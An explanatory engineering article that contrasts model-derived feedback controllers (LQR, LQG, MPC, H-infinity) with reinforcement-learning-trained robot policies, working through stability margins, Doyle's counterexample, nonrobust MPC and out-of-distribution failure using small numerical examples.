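# Controllers derived from a physical model and controllers trained on reward: predictability and performance

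## How a controller works, and two ways to build one

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. A drone's flight computer reads its gyroscopes and sets the speed of each rotor, many times a second. For most of the history of control engineering, people designed controllers by writing equations for how the machine behaves and working out the commands from them. Over the past decade, another method has spread through robotics, especially for walking machines and fast flight. Engineers train a neural network by trial and error, usually in simulation, until it earns a high score, and then connect it to the motors.

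A *model-driven controller* computes its commands from explicit equations, so an engineer can often work out before the first test what it will do and how inaccurate the equations can be before it fails. A *reward-trained controller* is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters are learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Such networks now control movements that are very hard to derive by hand, but nobody can explain in detail why they produce the commands they do, and some fail abruptly in conditions absent from their training.

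### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the machine being controlled, such as a drone or a heating system, the *plant*. Its *state* is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed for a cart, or joint angles and joint velocities for a robot arm. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurements, and the motors carry it out. This moves the plant to a new state, which the sensors measure again. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) contrasts this loop with playing back a prepared series of commands. Prepared commands don't change when something pushes the robot off its path, so nothing brings it back.

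Sensors rarely measure the whole state. A robot may measure its joint angles but have to infer its joint velocities. The missing values are usually estimated by an *observer*, a small program that runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, predicts the next sensor reading, and corrects its state estimate in proportion to the prediction error.

A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what follows. Let x be the deviation from where the plant ought to be, let u be the command, and let the plant move in steps according to

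x_next = 1.5x − u

With no command, a deviation of 1 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. The plant is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm. The controller has to use x to choose u at every step so that x shrinks towards zero.

### Commands from a model

The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the standard way to derive such a rule when the plant's equation is linear and the sensors or observer supply the full state. The engineer picks a cost that is quadratic in the state x and the command u, such as 2.2x² + u² per step. The first term penalizes deviation and the second penalizes effort. The engineer chooses their relative weights, and a larger weight on x² gives faster correction with larger commands.

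LQR then finds the rule with the lowest total cost over all future steps. Suppose the lowest possible total from state x is Px², for some number P still to be found. The best command minimises the cost of this step plus the cost of everything after it:

2.2x² + u² + P(1.5x − u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = 1.5P/(1 + P) × x. Putting that command back into the expression, and requiring the result to equal Px² again, leaves an equation for P alone:

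P = 2.2 + 2.25P/(1 + P)

This is the one-variable form of the Riccati equation, which *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives for any number of variables. The one-variable equation has roots 4 and −0.55. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so P is 4 and the rule is u = 1.2x.

With that rule, the plant follows x_next = 1.5x − 1.2x = 0.3x. A deviation of 1 falls to 0.3 and then to 0.09. A deviation of 1,000 falls in the same proportion, so the two cases don't need separate tests.

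The equation may be wrong. The difference between the design equations and the real plant is called *model mismatch*. If the true coefficient is a instead of the engineer's 1.5, the loop follows x_next = (a − 1.2)x, and x shrinks toward zero as long as a is between 0.2 and 2.2. This interval is the controller's *robustness margin* for this kind of error. Robustness theorems extend the calculation to plants with many variables, with some important exceptions.

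What holds everywhere for the equation may not hold everywhere for the machine. LQR places no limit on the command. At x = 1,000 the command is 1,200 units of effort, possibly more than any real motor can deliver. Most robots are also nonlinear, so engineers apply LQR to a linear approximation around a planned motion. Lee notes that after a large disturbance, the terms left out of the approximation may dominate, and the robot may recover slowly, settle into an unintended motion, or fall.

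*Model predictive control* (MPC) handles limits directly. It keeps the model and the cost function but minimises the cost while the machine runs. At each step, the software uses the model and the latest state estimate to predict where different command sequences would lead over a short horizon. It picks the lowest-cost sequence that respects the limits and sends only the first command. It then discards the rest of the sequence and plans again from the next measurement. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s.

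A controller with a short horizon can fail to stabilize the plant, as Lee shows on a plant of exactly this form. Suppose the controller looks one step ahead and penalizes only the present deviation and the present effort. The command that minimizes this cost is zero, because no part of the cost depends on where the plant goes next. If the controller repeats this plan, x grows by half at every step. Adding a *terminal cost* fixes this by penalizing the last predicted state, to account for everything beyond the horizon. If the penalty on the next state is s times its square and the penalty on effort is r times its square, the best command is u = 1.5s/(r + s) × x, and the loop is stable when s exceeds half of r. With s = 4r, the command is again 1.2x. The 4 is the P from the LQR calculation, and with that terminal cost, MPC without limits gives the LQR command whatever the horizon.

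The two differ once there are limits. Lee's example is a cart rolling towards a wall at 1 metre per second with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 metres per second every second. It needs 0.25 metres to stop. If only 0.15 metres remain before the required clearance, no permitted command will preserve that clearance, and the optimisation problem has no solution. The software can detect this and switch to a fallback, but the fallback may not be good enough. The estimate, the optimisation and the communication must also all finish before the next command is due. Contact makes that deadline difficult to meet, because a foot may stick, slip or leave the ground, and the planner must then make discrete choices as well as continuous ones.

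### A policy from rewards

Reinforcement learning does most of that computation before the machine runs. The engineer supplies a *reward*, a number that scores each step, and a training algorithm searches for a *policy*, a function from observations to commands, that yields the most total reward over an episode. The reward can be the LQR cost with its sign flipped, −(2.2x² + u²). Maximising it is then the same as minimising the cost, and a perfect search would find u = 1.2x.

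The search works by sampling. For each observation the network gives the centre and width of a bell curve, and the program draws the command from that curve, so that it tries slightly different commands each time. It runs an episode in the simulator and adds up the rewards. Then it adjusts the network by an estimate of the *policy gradient*, the direction in which the expected total reward rises fastest:

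gradient = average of (total reward × gradient of the log-probability of the commands drawn)

In the one-variable plant, suppose that at x = 0.5 the curve is centred on 0.4 and the draw is 0.6. The update shifts the centre for x = 0.5 upwards if the episode then goes better than expected, and downwards if it goes worse. A second network, the critic, supplies the expected result, which makes the estimate less noisy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version of the method, also restrains how far a single update moves the policy. The algorithm doesn't need the equation 1.5x − u. It only needs the simulator to return the next state and the reward, which is why the field calls such methods "model-free".

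In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in full how they trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to return tennis balls. Plain PPO never converged on the task, so they recorded five hours of strokes and footwork from five amateur players and trained a network to reproduce those movements on the robot. A second policy then learned with PPO to combine and correct the movements. In each simulated episode, the robot faced eight balls, one every two seconds. The reward gave a weight of 200 to a successful hit, 10 to approaching the ball and 30 to where it landed, with −200 for a fall or a miss and many small penalties on things such as torque and jerky motion. The finished policy issues commands 50 times a second.

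Each weight in such a list influences what the policy learns, and a policy can score highly while behaving in ways nobody wanted. Zhang and colleagues kept the second policy close to the recorded movements. When they removed that constraint, simulated forehand success fell only from 96.5% to 93.1%, but average joint acceleration rose by nearly half because the reward penalised jittery movement too weakly to prevent it.

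A policy that works in the simulator can fail on the robot because of model mismatch. The standard remedy is *domain randomization*. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the simulator draws new physical parameters at each training episode and many randomized copies run in parallel. Figure, a humanoid-robot company, reports in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it ran thousands of simulated robots at once, each with different physical parameters, and gathered years of experience in a few hours.

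For linear plants, Fujinami and colleagues define domain randomization as choosing the controller with the lowest average cost over a distribution of possible plants. They place it between two older approaches: trusting a single best estimate of the plant, and guarding against the worst plant in a plausible set. They proved that, with plenty of data, averaging over a suitably chosen distribution improves with further data at the best possible rate, as does trusting the estimate. Guarding against the worst case did better when data were scarce.

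The one-variable plant also shows the problem with randomizing too widely. A rule u = kx keeps the loop stable only for coefficients within 1 of k, so no single k can stabilize two plants whose coefficients differ by 2 or more. Even when the coefficients differ by much less than 2, the policy has to compromise. Lee warns that, in practice, a policy that must cope with very different dynamics tends to be cautious on all of them, including those of the real system.

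Randomization, used with judgement, can determine whether a policy works. In the tennis experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the robot's body mass by 25% either way, as well as the ball's bounce, its air drag and the noise in its measured position. On the real robot, the full policy returned 90.9% of forehands into the court, compared with 16.7% for a version trained without variation in the ball's physics. The counts are small (the percentages fit ten successes in eleven and one in six), but backhands showed the same pattern, with 77.8% against 25%.

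### Two laws that agree until they don't

Suppose training starts every episode of the one-variable plant with x between −1 and 1, and succeeds perfectly, so the network outputs exactly 1.2x over that range. Suppose also that the output stays at 1.2 for every x above 1 and at −1.2 for every x below −1.

No test inside the range can distinguish this law from the LQR rule. Both give x_next = 0.3x there, so an episode that starts in the range stays in it, and the two controllers always issue the same commands. Above 1, the plant under the flat law follows x_next = 1.5x − 1.2, which has a balance point at 2.4. A deviation between 1 and 2.4 still shrinks, but one above 2.4 grows without limit because its distance from 2.4 is multiplied by 1.5 at every step.

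| Law | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1.2x | 2 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Flat outside −1 to 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| u = 1.2x | 3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Flat outside −1 to 1 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.75 | 4.43 | 5.44 |

A careful tester who tried a starting point of 2, twice the training range, would see a somewhat slow recovery and might well approve the controller.

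The flat extension is one possibility, chosen for illustration. Training does not determine the network's output outside the range, because the updates depend on the states that episodes visit. The output elsewhere depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and what it learned from nearby states. Another network with the same perfect record might continue along the line 1.2x and work, or bend back towards zero and fail sooner than the flat one. A policy's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of conditions it meets in training. Conditions that training did not cover, or covered very rarely, are *out of distribution*.

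Domain randomization does not automatically help here. If the simulator draws the plant's coefficient from between 1.2 and 1.8, the deviation under u = 1.2x still shrinks to at most 0.6 of its former size at each step. Episodes therefore still never leave the range, and x = 3 remains unexplored. An engineer would have to think to randomize the starting states too, or to add pushes. Mismatch also makes the flat law worse in a way that testing near zero would miss. If the true coefficient is 2, both laws still work inside the range, but the flat law's point of no return drops from 2.4 to 1.2.

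If the motor could not deliver more than 1.2 units, the LQR rule would also fail at the same point, and no controller could recover from beyond it. But an engineer who knows the motor's limit and the plant's equation can calculate that point, 2.4, in one line of arithmetic before building anything.

### Three senses of predictability

People who call one controller more predictable than another may mean different things. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to what a system will do and separates it from reliability, since a failure can be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes anticipating a system's behaviour from explaining it and from fully verifying it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats unpredictability, which complicates verification, as a separate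 problem from lack of explainability, which makes failures harder to diagnose. For controllers, it helps to distinguish between forecasting the command, proving a property of the loop, and explaining a failure.

The command is the easiest thing to forecast, and reward-trained controllers make this fairly simple. A plain network that runs without random sampling gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who has the weights can enter x = 3 and get 1.2. MPC commands can be harder to forecast because the software often stops the optimisation early to meet the deadline and starts each search from the previous plan. The command therefore depends on stored solver data as well as on the state, as Lee points out.

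A proof about the loop covers infinitely many states, and it must account for both the plant and the controller. For u = 1.2x, the proof is one line, x_next = 0.3x. The flat law also has a short proof because its formula is short, though the result it proves is less favorable. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights has no such short formula, and evaluating it at a million points establishes its behavior only at those points.

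Explaining a failure means finding which assumption failed. If x grows under the LQR rule, either the coefficient has left the interval from 0.2 to 2.2, the sensor is misreporting x, or the motor is not delivering u. The model also provides a test, because each new reading should be 0.3 times the last. Lee recommends comparing predictions with measurements in MPC too, but warns that a large gap may come from a poor model, a poor state estimate or bad timing. When x grows under the flat law, the plant is still following its equation exactly, and the sensor and motor are working. An investigator can establish that x was outside the training range, but cannot tell from the network's weights why its output went flat there instead of continuing to rise.

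### Where the model sits

In most working systems, controllers trained on reward also rely on physics. For example, Sony AI describes the control system of its table tennis robot, Ace, as "model-free reinforcement learning" that works "without reliance on pre-programmed models". Sony AI also says on its page about the robot that the policy trained inside a physics-accurate simulation. Both descriptions can be true because the training algorithm has no access to the simulator's internals, even though the people who wrote the simulator built physics into it.

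Huxiu's *从打球机器人，看Physical AI 的路线之争* (2026), an essay on ball-playing robots from a Chinese technology outlet, follows this shift through several machines. An arm built at MIT uses its equations in the controller as it plays. With each new sighting of the ball, it predicts the ball's flight, works out where the racket must be at impact, and solves for a swing within the arm's limits. Google DeepMind's table tennis robot used its physics earlier, in a simulator that generated experience for training. Zhang and colleagues went further with the tennis-playing humanoid. They wrote down an equation for air drag but let its coefficient vary between 0.01 and 0.04 rather than trying to measure it precisely, so the physics defined a range of plausible conditions. Engineers still had to decide which quantities to vary and how far.

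Controllers trained on reward also tend to keep classical feedback beneath the learned policy. The tennis policy outputs targets for the joints, and a conventional feedback rule converts them into torques. Figure runs its walking policy's output through a fast torque-control loop to compensate for errors in its simulation of the motors.

Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots", but such a policy can fail even in simulation. In the one-variable example, the simulator and the plant were identical, yet the flat law still lost control at 2.4. The failure came from a gap in the states visited during training, which better physics would not have closed.

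The two methods differ in where they use the model and in what an engineer can infer from it afterwards. A model-driven controller either uses its equations during operation or is itself a short formula derived from them, and an engineer can use the same equations to work out the conditions under which it will work. A reward-trained controller uses the equations only in the simulator, during training. The engineer can still use them to run as many further trials as time allows, but they describe only the plant, not the network that controls it.

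## What can be proved about controllers derived from a model

For a plant with one variable, an engineer can find the robustness margin with a line of arithmetic. Real machines have many interacting variables, so the engineer needs theorems. Some theorems guarantee surprisingly large margins, while others show that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail on a plant that differs only minutely from that model.

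### The guarantee for LQR

Suppose an engineer designs a controller for a motor that produces one unit of force per unit of command, but the machine's actual motor produces m units. A weak battery might give an m of 0.8, and a stronger replacement motor an m of 1.3. The *gain margin* is the range of m over which the loop remains stable.

The *phase margin* is the extra delay, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop tolerates at the frequency where a signal travels round the loop and returns at its original size. Engineers treat the loop's motion as a sum of sine waves, and a late command shifts each wave by part of its 360-degree cycle. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the plant the way it is already going.

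LQR has large gain and phase margins if the controller receives the full state. In a 1975 MIT master's thesis, P. K. Wong proved that the loop stays stable if the gain on any command falls by up to half or rises without limit, even when several gains change at once. A year later, Michael Safonov and Michael Athans proved that the loop also tolerates a phase shift of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle, in every command. Safonov and Fan (1997) recount this history in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*.

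These margins are guaranteed for any linear plant that LQR can stabilise, however heavily the cost function penalises deviation, but only if the controller acts continuously. The controller in the one-variable example acts in steps, and its loop is stable only for m between 0.42 and 2.08. The margins also apply only to errors at the point where the command enters the plant. An error in how the plant's variables affect one another needs a separate calculation.

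### Doyle's counterexample

Without full measurements, LQR must use an observer's estimate of the state. The *Kalman filter* is the observer with the smallest average error when the noise is random and the engineer knows its intensity. LQR combined with a Kalman filter is called the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller. Even if the engineer designs the two parts separately, the combination provably has the lowest average cost that any controller can achieve on the model.

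By the mid-1970s this theory was producing poor results. Safonov and Fan describe a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended modifying the theory's results with "common sense pragmatic techniques". Nobody had yet determined whether LQG kept LQR's stability margins.

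In 1978 John Doyle settled the matter with a plant of two states:

rate of change of x1 = x1 + x2 + w

rate of change of x2 = x2 + u + w

measurement y = x1 + v

Here w is noise of intensity σ that disturbs both states equally, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x1 + x2)² + u². The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter adds d times its prediction error to each estimate, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

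If the controller could measure both states, it would not need the filter, and the loop's stability would depend on the polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1. A loop with a quadratic polynomial like this is stable exactly when all the coefficients are positive, so m must exceed 2/f. Since f is always more than 4, the loop stays stable if m falls to a half, and m has no upper limit, as Wong's theorem guarantees.

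With the filter in the loop, the polynomial has degree four, and its last coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)df. This too must be positive, so m must be below 1 + 1/(df). Because d and f are both greater than 4, a 6.25% increase in gain destabilises the loop whatever the values of q and σ. With both set to 1, the loop becomes unstable when the gain is 5.6% too high or 7.9% too low. Above the upper limit the state drifts steadily away, and below the lower limit it oscillates with growing amplitude, about once every ten seconds if the equations are in seconds. Raising q or σ makes df larger, so the tolerance for an increase in gain shrinks towards zero.

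The trouble arises because the filter's model of the plant fixes m at 1. If the real motor pushes harder than that, the measured motion differs from the filter's prediction, and the filter corrects its estimates as if noise had caused the difference. In its noise model, w acts equally on both states, so the filter corrects both estimates by the same amount, even though the extra push acted directly only on x2. A large d makes the correction large, and a large f turns it into a large command.

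The severity depends heavily on that noise model. This table gives the limits on m for several designs, all with q = 1:

| Design | Lowest stable m | Highest stable m |
|---|---|---|
| Both states measured | 0.47 | no limit |
| Filter assumes noise in both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Filter assumes noise in both states, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 |
| Filter assumes noise in x2 only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
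| Filter assumes noise in x2 only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 |

The last row shows a remedy that engineers have used since. The designer builds the filter on the assumption that the noise enters where the command enters, and greatly exaggerates its intensity. This restores most of the LQR margin. The filter is then no longer the best one for the machine's actual noise, so the controller loses some accuracy in ordinary conditions but better tolerates a wrong model.

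Even with the good margins in the first row, a larger phase margin doesn't always mean that the loop tolerates more delay. With both states measured and q = 1, the phase margin is 62 degrees, which on this plant corresponds to a delay of 0.27 seconds. Raising q to a million increases the phase margin to almost 90 degrees, but the loop then reacts about 250 times faster, and a delay of 0.0016 seconds is enough to destabilise it.

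So LQG has no guaranteed stability margin in general, and the engineer has to work out the margin for each design. For Doyle's plant, that takes a few lines of algebra and no experiment. Adaptive controllers retune themselves in operation, as the one aboard the X-15 research aircraft that crashed in 1967 did. They turned out to have a similar weakness. Safonov and Fan date that discovery to 1980, when studies at MIT found that the standard adaptive algorithms of the day had vanishingly small robustness.

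### How MPC is proved stable

MPC computes each command by solving an optimisation problem, so there is usually no short formula for the command and no polynomial to inspect. Stability proofs for MPC use the optimal cost as a measure of progress. If that cost falls at every step and reaches zero only at the target, the state must approach the target. A quantity with this property is called a *Lyapunov function*.

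Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, set out what the designer must supply: a *terminal region* around the target, in which every plan must end; a terminal cost; and a simple feedback rule for use inside the region. The machine may never use this rule, but the proof depends on it. The rule must keep the state inside the region, and each step under it must lower the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step. In the one-variable example, the terminal cost 4x² and the rule u = 1.2x meet this last condition exactly.

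The proof starts with a plan of, say, ten commands that the software has found and that ends in the terminal region. The machine carries out the first command. If the model is exact, the other nine are still a valid plan and still lead to the terminal region. Adding one command from the simple rule makes ten again. The new plan no longer includes the cost of the step already taken, and the terminal cost falls by at least the cost of the added step. The new plan's total cost is therefore lower than the last one's by at least the cost of the step already taken. The optimiser can use this plan or find one with an even lower cost.

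This argument holds even if the software doesn't find the best plan. For a nonlinear plant it may not, because the optimisation can have many local minima and the software may run out of time. Allan and colleagues proved that stability still holds when the search starts from the shifted plan and accepts any result with an objective value no higher than that plan's.

### Stable in theory, with no tolerance at all

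The proof assumes that the model is exact. Control theorists call such results *nominal*, meaning that they neglect model mismatch, as Grüne (2013) does in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*. Even a small mismatch can do great harm. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) presents nonlinear MPC controllers that are stable on the exact model but lose stability under arbitrarily small disturbances.

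Andrew Teel, one of the paper's four authors, also devised an example small enough to work through by hand. The plant has two states, its command u must lie between −1 and 1, and |x| is the distance of the state from the target at (0, 0):

next x1 = x1(1 − u)

next x2 = |x|u

The controller plans two steps ahead, and every plan must end exactly on the target. If x1 is anything other than zero, the only plan that works is u = 1 followed by u = 0. From (1, 1), this plan takes the state to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0). If x1 is already zero, u = 0 reaches the target in one step. The controller therefore brings the plant to the target within two steps from any starting point, and a simulation without noise would show it succeeding every time, however many starting points were tested.

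Suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to both states at every step. From (1, 1) the plant moves to (0.001, 1.415). Because x1 is not exactly zero, the controller issues u = 1 again instead of moving on to u = 0. The next state is (0.001, 1.416), and the same thing happens. The controller never reaches the second half of its plan, and the distance from the target grows by about 0.001 per step forever. A smaller disturbance slows the growth but does not stop it.

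Teel's controller makes a completely different decision when x1 moves from zero to almost zero. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, emphasise that such a jump, in both the command and the optimal cost, is necessary for this kind of failure. In their examples, the jump arises when the optimisation includes limits on the state, or when a terminal constraint is combined with a short horizon. The disturbances can hold the plant far from its target while the optimisation problem still has a solution, so software that checks only whether the problem is solvable would not detect the failure. This kind of failure does not occur in linear plants with convex limits.

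Later work has narrowed the danger considerably. Allan and colleagues proved that MPC tolerates small disturbances and measurement errors if the model and costs are continuous, the terminal region has some width, and the controller treats limits on the state as penalties instead of absolute prohibitions. Limits on the command may stay absolute. The width matters because, after a small disturbance, the old commands in the shifted plan lead to a slightly different state. The simple rule moves states on the edge of the region into its interior, so a plan that ends slightly off course still ends inside the region. In Teel's example the region is a single point, so any error makes the plan miss it.

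A single-point region does not always make the loop fragile, though. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, studied a plant in which each command adds u to one state and u³ to the other. The MPC controller plans three steps ahead, and each plan must end exactly on the target. The optimal cost jumps along a curve that runs right up to the target. The loop is still robust, because its first move always takes the state into a region that the curve doesn't enter, and the gap between that region and the curve widens with distance from the target. A jump in the optimal cost is therefore a reason to check robustness, but it doesn't prove that the loop lacks it.

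In his lecture slides *Nonlinear model predictive control*, Rawlings (2025) presents robustness to small disturbances as a minimum requirement for a useful controller, since every control system fails under large ones, such as the tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant. The theorem of Allan and colleagues establishes this robustness for disturbances below some positive bound, but it does not give the size of that bound.

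The guarantee also requires a bound on measurement error, and the error of a Kalman filter that uses a wrong model may not stay within one. In Doyle's loop, the error in the estimate grows along with the state because the mistaken gain affects both. Where MPC gives the same commands as LQR, adding a Kalman filter makes it equivalent to LQG, so it has no guaranteed margin either.

A designer can make the controller plan for disturbances up to a set size. One method tightens the limits inside the optimisation, so that the real plant stays within the true limits even after the worst such disturbance. If the one-variable plant faced disturbances of up to 0.1 per step, the planner would have to reserve 0.17 units of command for corrections. Another method, min-max MPC, minimises the cost under the worst disturbance at every step. Allan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that it requires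 a lot of computation and often performs poorly.

### What robustness costs

H-infinity control, a worst-case counterpart to LQR, minimises the cost under the most damaging disturbance of a given energy. It has proofs of robustness, but engineers often find it too conservative for everyday use. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how much performance this caution sacrifices, starting with plants whose full state is measured. A follow-up, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), added estimation.

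They mixed the two views of noise in one equation:

next x = Ax + Bu + w + δ

The matrices A and B describe the plant, w is random noise, and δ is a disturbance chosen by an imaginary adversary. The adversary knows the state and the noise only up to the present, and the average power of its disturbances is limited. The problem reduces to ordinary LQR when δ is zero and to H-infinity control when w is zero. When both are present, the best controller is still a fixed linear rule, and a modified Riccati equation gives its coefficients.

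The calculation penalizes the adversary by γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. When γ is large, the adversary does little and the rule approaches LQR. As γ decreases, the adversary becomes stronger and the rule more cautious. Below a certain γ, no controller can keep the adversary's gains finite.

In the one-variable example, the most cautious rule is u = 1.5x, and the LQR rule is u = 1.2x. Under random noise, the cautious rule has an average cost of 4.45 per unit of noise variance, 11% more than the LQR rule's 4. Under the worst disturbance, its cost is 4.45 per unit of energy, 40% less than the LQR rule's 7.43.

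The adversary also represents errors in the model. When there is no random noise, the adversary's best disturbance is proportional to the state the plant was about to reach. The disturbed plant then moves exactly as an undisturbed plant with slightly different A and B would, so a controller that guards against this adversary also guards against a particular kind of model error.

Lee and colleagues bounded the extra cost that the cautious rule incurs when only random noise is present. Leaving out constants that depend on other features of the plant and the cost, the bounds are

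σ²η²/γ⁴ ≤ extra cost ≤ σ²/(γ⁴ν)

where σ² is now the variance of the random noise. The number ν measures how well the commands can move the state in the direction that is hardest to push. Control engineers read it off the *controllability gramian*, a matrix that adds up the effect of commands over time. The number η measures how far disturbances can push the plant in its most exposed direction while LQR is controlling it.

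When ν is large, the motors can strongly influence every part of the state, and the upper bound guarantees that robustness sacrifices little performance. When ν is small, that guarantee weakens, but a large upper bound does not prove that the loss is large. The lower bound proves that some performance must be lost, and it rises with η, so the loss has to be large for a plant that disturbances can still move easily under its optimal controller.

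Lee and colleagues found a similar result for estimation. Making an estimator robust reduces its performance more when some part of the state barely affects the sensor readings, a property called poor *observability*. In a one-variable version of the problem, the loss also grows as the plant approaches instability.

Numerical tests on a plant with two variables showed the same trends. The command moves the second variable, which adds ρ times its own value to the first at each step. When ρ is small, the command has little effect on the first variable, and a sensor that reads only the first variable gives little information about the second. The trade-off between performance and robustness grew worse as ρ fell, both for control with the full state measured and for estimation alone. When the controller had to work from estimates, the two effects compounded. In a model of pole balancing by camera,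 the lower the point on the pole that the camera watched, the less its image revealed about the state and the worse the trade-off became.

The bounds are less useful as formulas for an actual design. In the one-variable estimation example, the lower bound stayed close to the true cost, but the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The upper bounds also hold only when the adversary is weak enough. An engineer can use the bounds to see which features of a plant make robustness greatly reduce performance, then compute the actual costs of a few candidate controllers, which is easy once the matrices are known.

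This trade-off complicates comparisons with reward-trained controllers. If a trained policy outperforms a model-derived controller in the conditions both were designed for, the difference may come partly from the engineer's choice to make the model-derived controller conservative. Domain randomization can make a trained policy conservative too. A fair comparison must also include tests of both controllers outside their design conditions.

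Testing also has to cover conditions that no proof included. Wong's theorem covers a wrong gain on the commands, Allan and colleagues cover disturbances below some unknown size, and Lee and colleagues cover an adversary with a fixed limit on its power. Proofs about neural networks, where they exist, depend on similar conditions. A jammed valve or a sensor stuck at its last reading may fall outside all of these, and then the engineer has no guarantee. But the engineer can read the conditions before the machine runs and can often check during operation whether they still hold.

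## Why trained controllers fail outside their training conditions

A stability proof includes the conditions under which it holds. Reinforcement learning provides no such conditions, only an objective to maximise, and trained controllers fail in several ways because of what that objective leaves out.

### What the objective leaves open

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write the usual objective as an expected sum of discounted rewards:

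V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that varies in training, including the starting state, the noise and, under domain randomization, the physical parameters of the plant.

A condition that never occurs in training does not affect this average. Two policies that differ only under that condition therefore get the same score, as the LQR rule and the flat law did in the one-variable example. Longer training on the same distribution gives no reason to prefer either policy.

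Rare conditions count toward the average reward, but their effect may be too small to matter. Suppose the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, one episode in a thousand has an icy floor, and the policy falls on ice every time. Those falls lower the average by at most 0.001. If the total otherwise varies by about 0.1 between episodes, it takes about 10,000 episodes to reduce the random error of the average to 0.001. A training run that stops when the score levels off may well stop before the policy can walk on ice.

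Discounting weakens the objective further by giving later events less weight. With γ = 0.99 and 50 commands a second, a fall ten seconds after a command has a weight of only 0.0066 in the assessment of that command. Even instability can receive a small penalty. A deviation that grows by 0.4% per step doubles about every 174 steps, yet the discounted sum of its squares stays finite because the weights shrink faster than the squares grow.

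LQR has no discount, so an unstable loop has infinite cost. Vernade and colleagues point out that the lowest LQR cost is a Lyapunov function. It falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step, so the optimal controller is stable. The discounted objective used to train controllers on reward does not guarantee stability. Designers who want stability or limits on the state have to write them into the reward, and the policy may still violate them during training.

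Whether an average reveals a rare failure also depends on how large the penalty for failing can be. In the linear problems that Fujinami and colleagues studied, the cost has no upper limit, so a controller that fails to stabilise even one in a thousand of the randomised plants has an infinite average cost. Rewards for robots are usually finite. For example, the tennis-playing humanoid's reward penalised a fall no more than a missed ball, so enough hits could make up for an occasional fall.

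### How a network extends beyond its data

Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input space into a finite number of regions and applies a different linear formula in each. A straight path away from the data eventually crosses a last boundary, after which the same formula applies however far the path continues.

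*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that a neural network's output approaches a straight line almost immediately outside the training range. It also proves that the output of a two-layer network quickly approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, under the idealised assumption that the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitesimally small steps.

Linear extrapolation is correct when the control rule is itself linear, as in LQR. A ReLU network can learn such a rule and extend it correctly if its training data are diverse enough, which *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes to the way the network represents functions. But a humanoid that leans too far has to stop correcting with its ankles and take a step, and extending the ankle torque linearly will not produce a step.

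Other kinds of unit behave differently. *Exactness at Inference* measured a network of GELUs, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU, and found that its output diverged on both sides. It would be easy to guess wrongly from the shape of a single GELU, which approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, that the network would grow without limit on only one side.

Motors have limits, so designers often pass the network's output through a function that levels off at the largest permitted command. Vernade and colleagues do this for Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Far from the training data, a network whose output keeps rising or falling steeply will command full power in one direction, and training has not tested whether that direction is right.

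Model-driven controllers also extrapolate. LQR does so when a large disturbance pushes a nonlinear robot far from its planned motion. But the engineer knows which terms the linear approximation dropped and can estimate where they begin to matter. That advantage largely disappears if MPC uses a neural network as its model.

### Small errors in a feedback loop

A controller's mistake changes the state from which it must choose its next command, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Suppose slightly wrong commands add 0.01 to the deviation at every step. If the control loop multiplies the existing deviation by 0.9 per step, the total never exceeds 0.1, but if it multiplies it by 1.1, the total reaches 11.6 after 50 steps.

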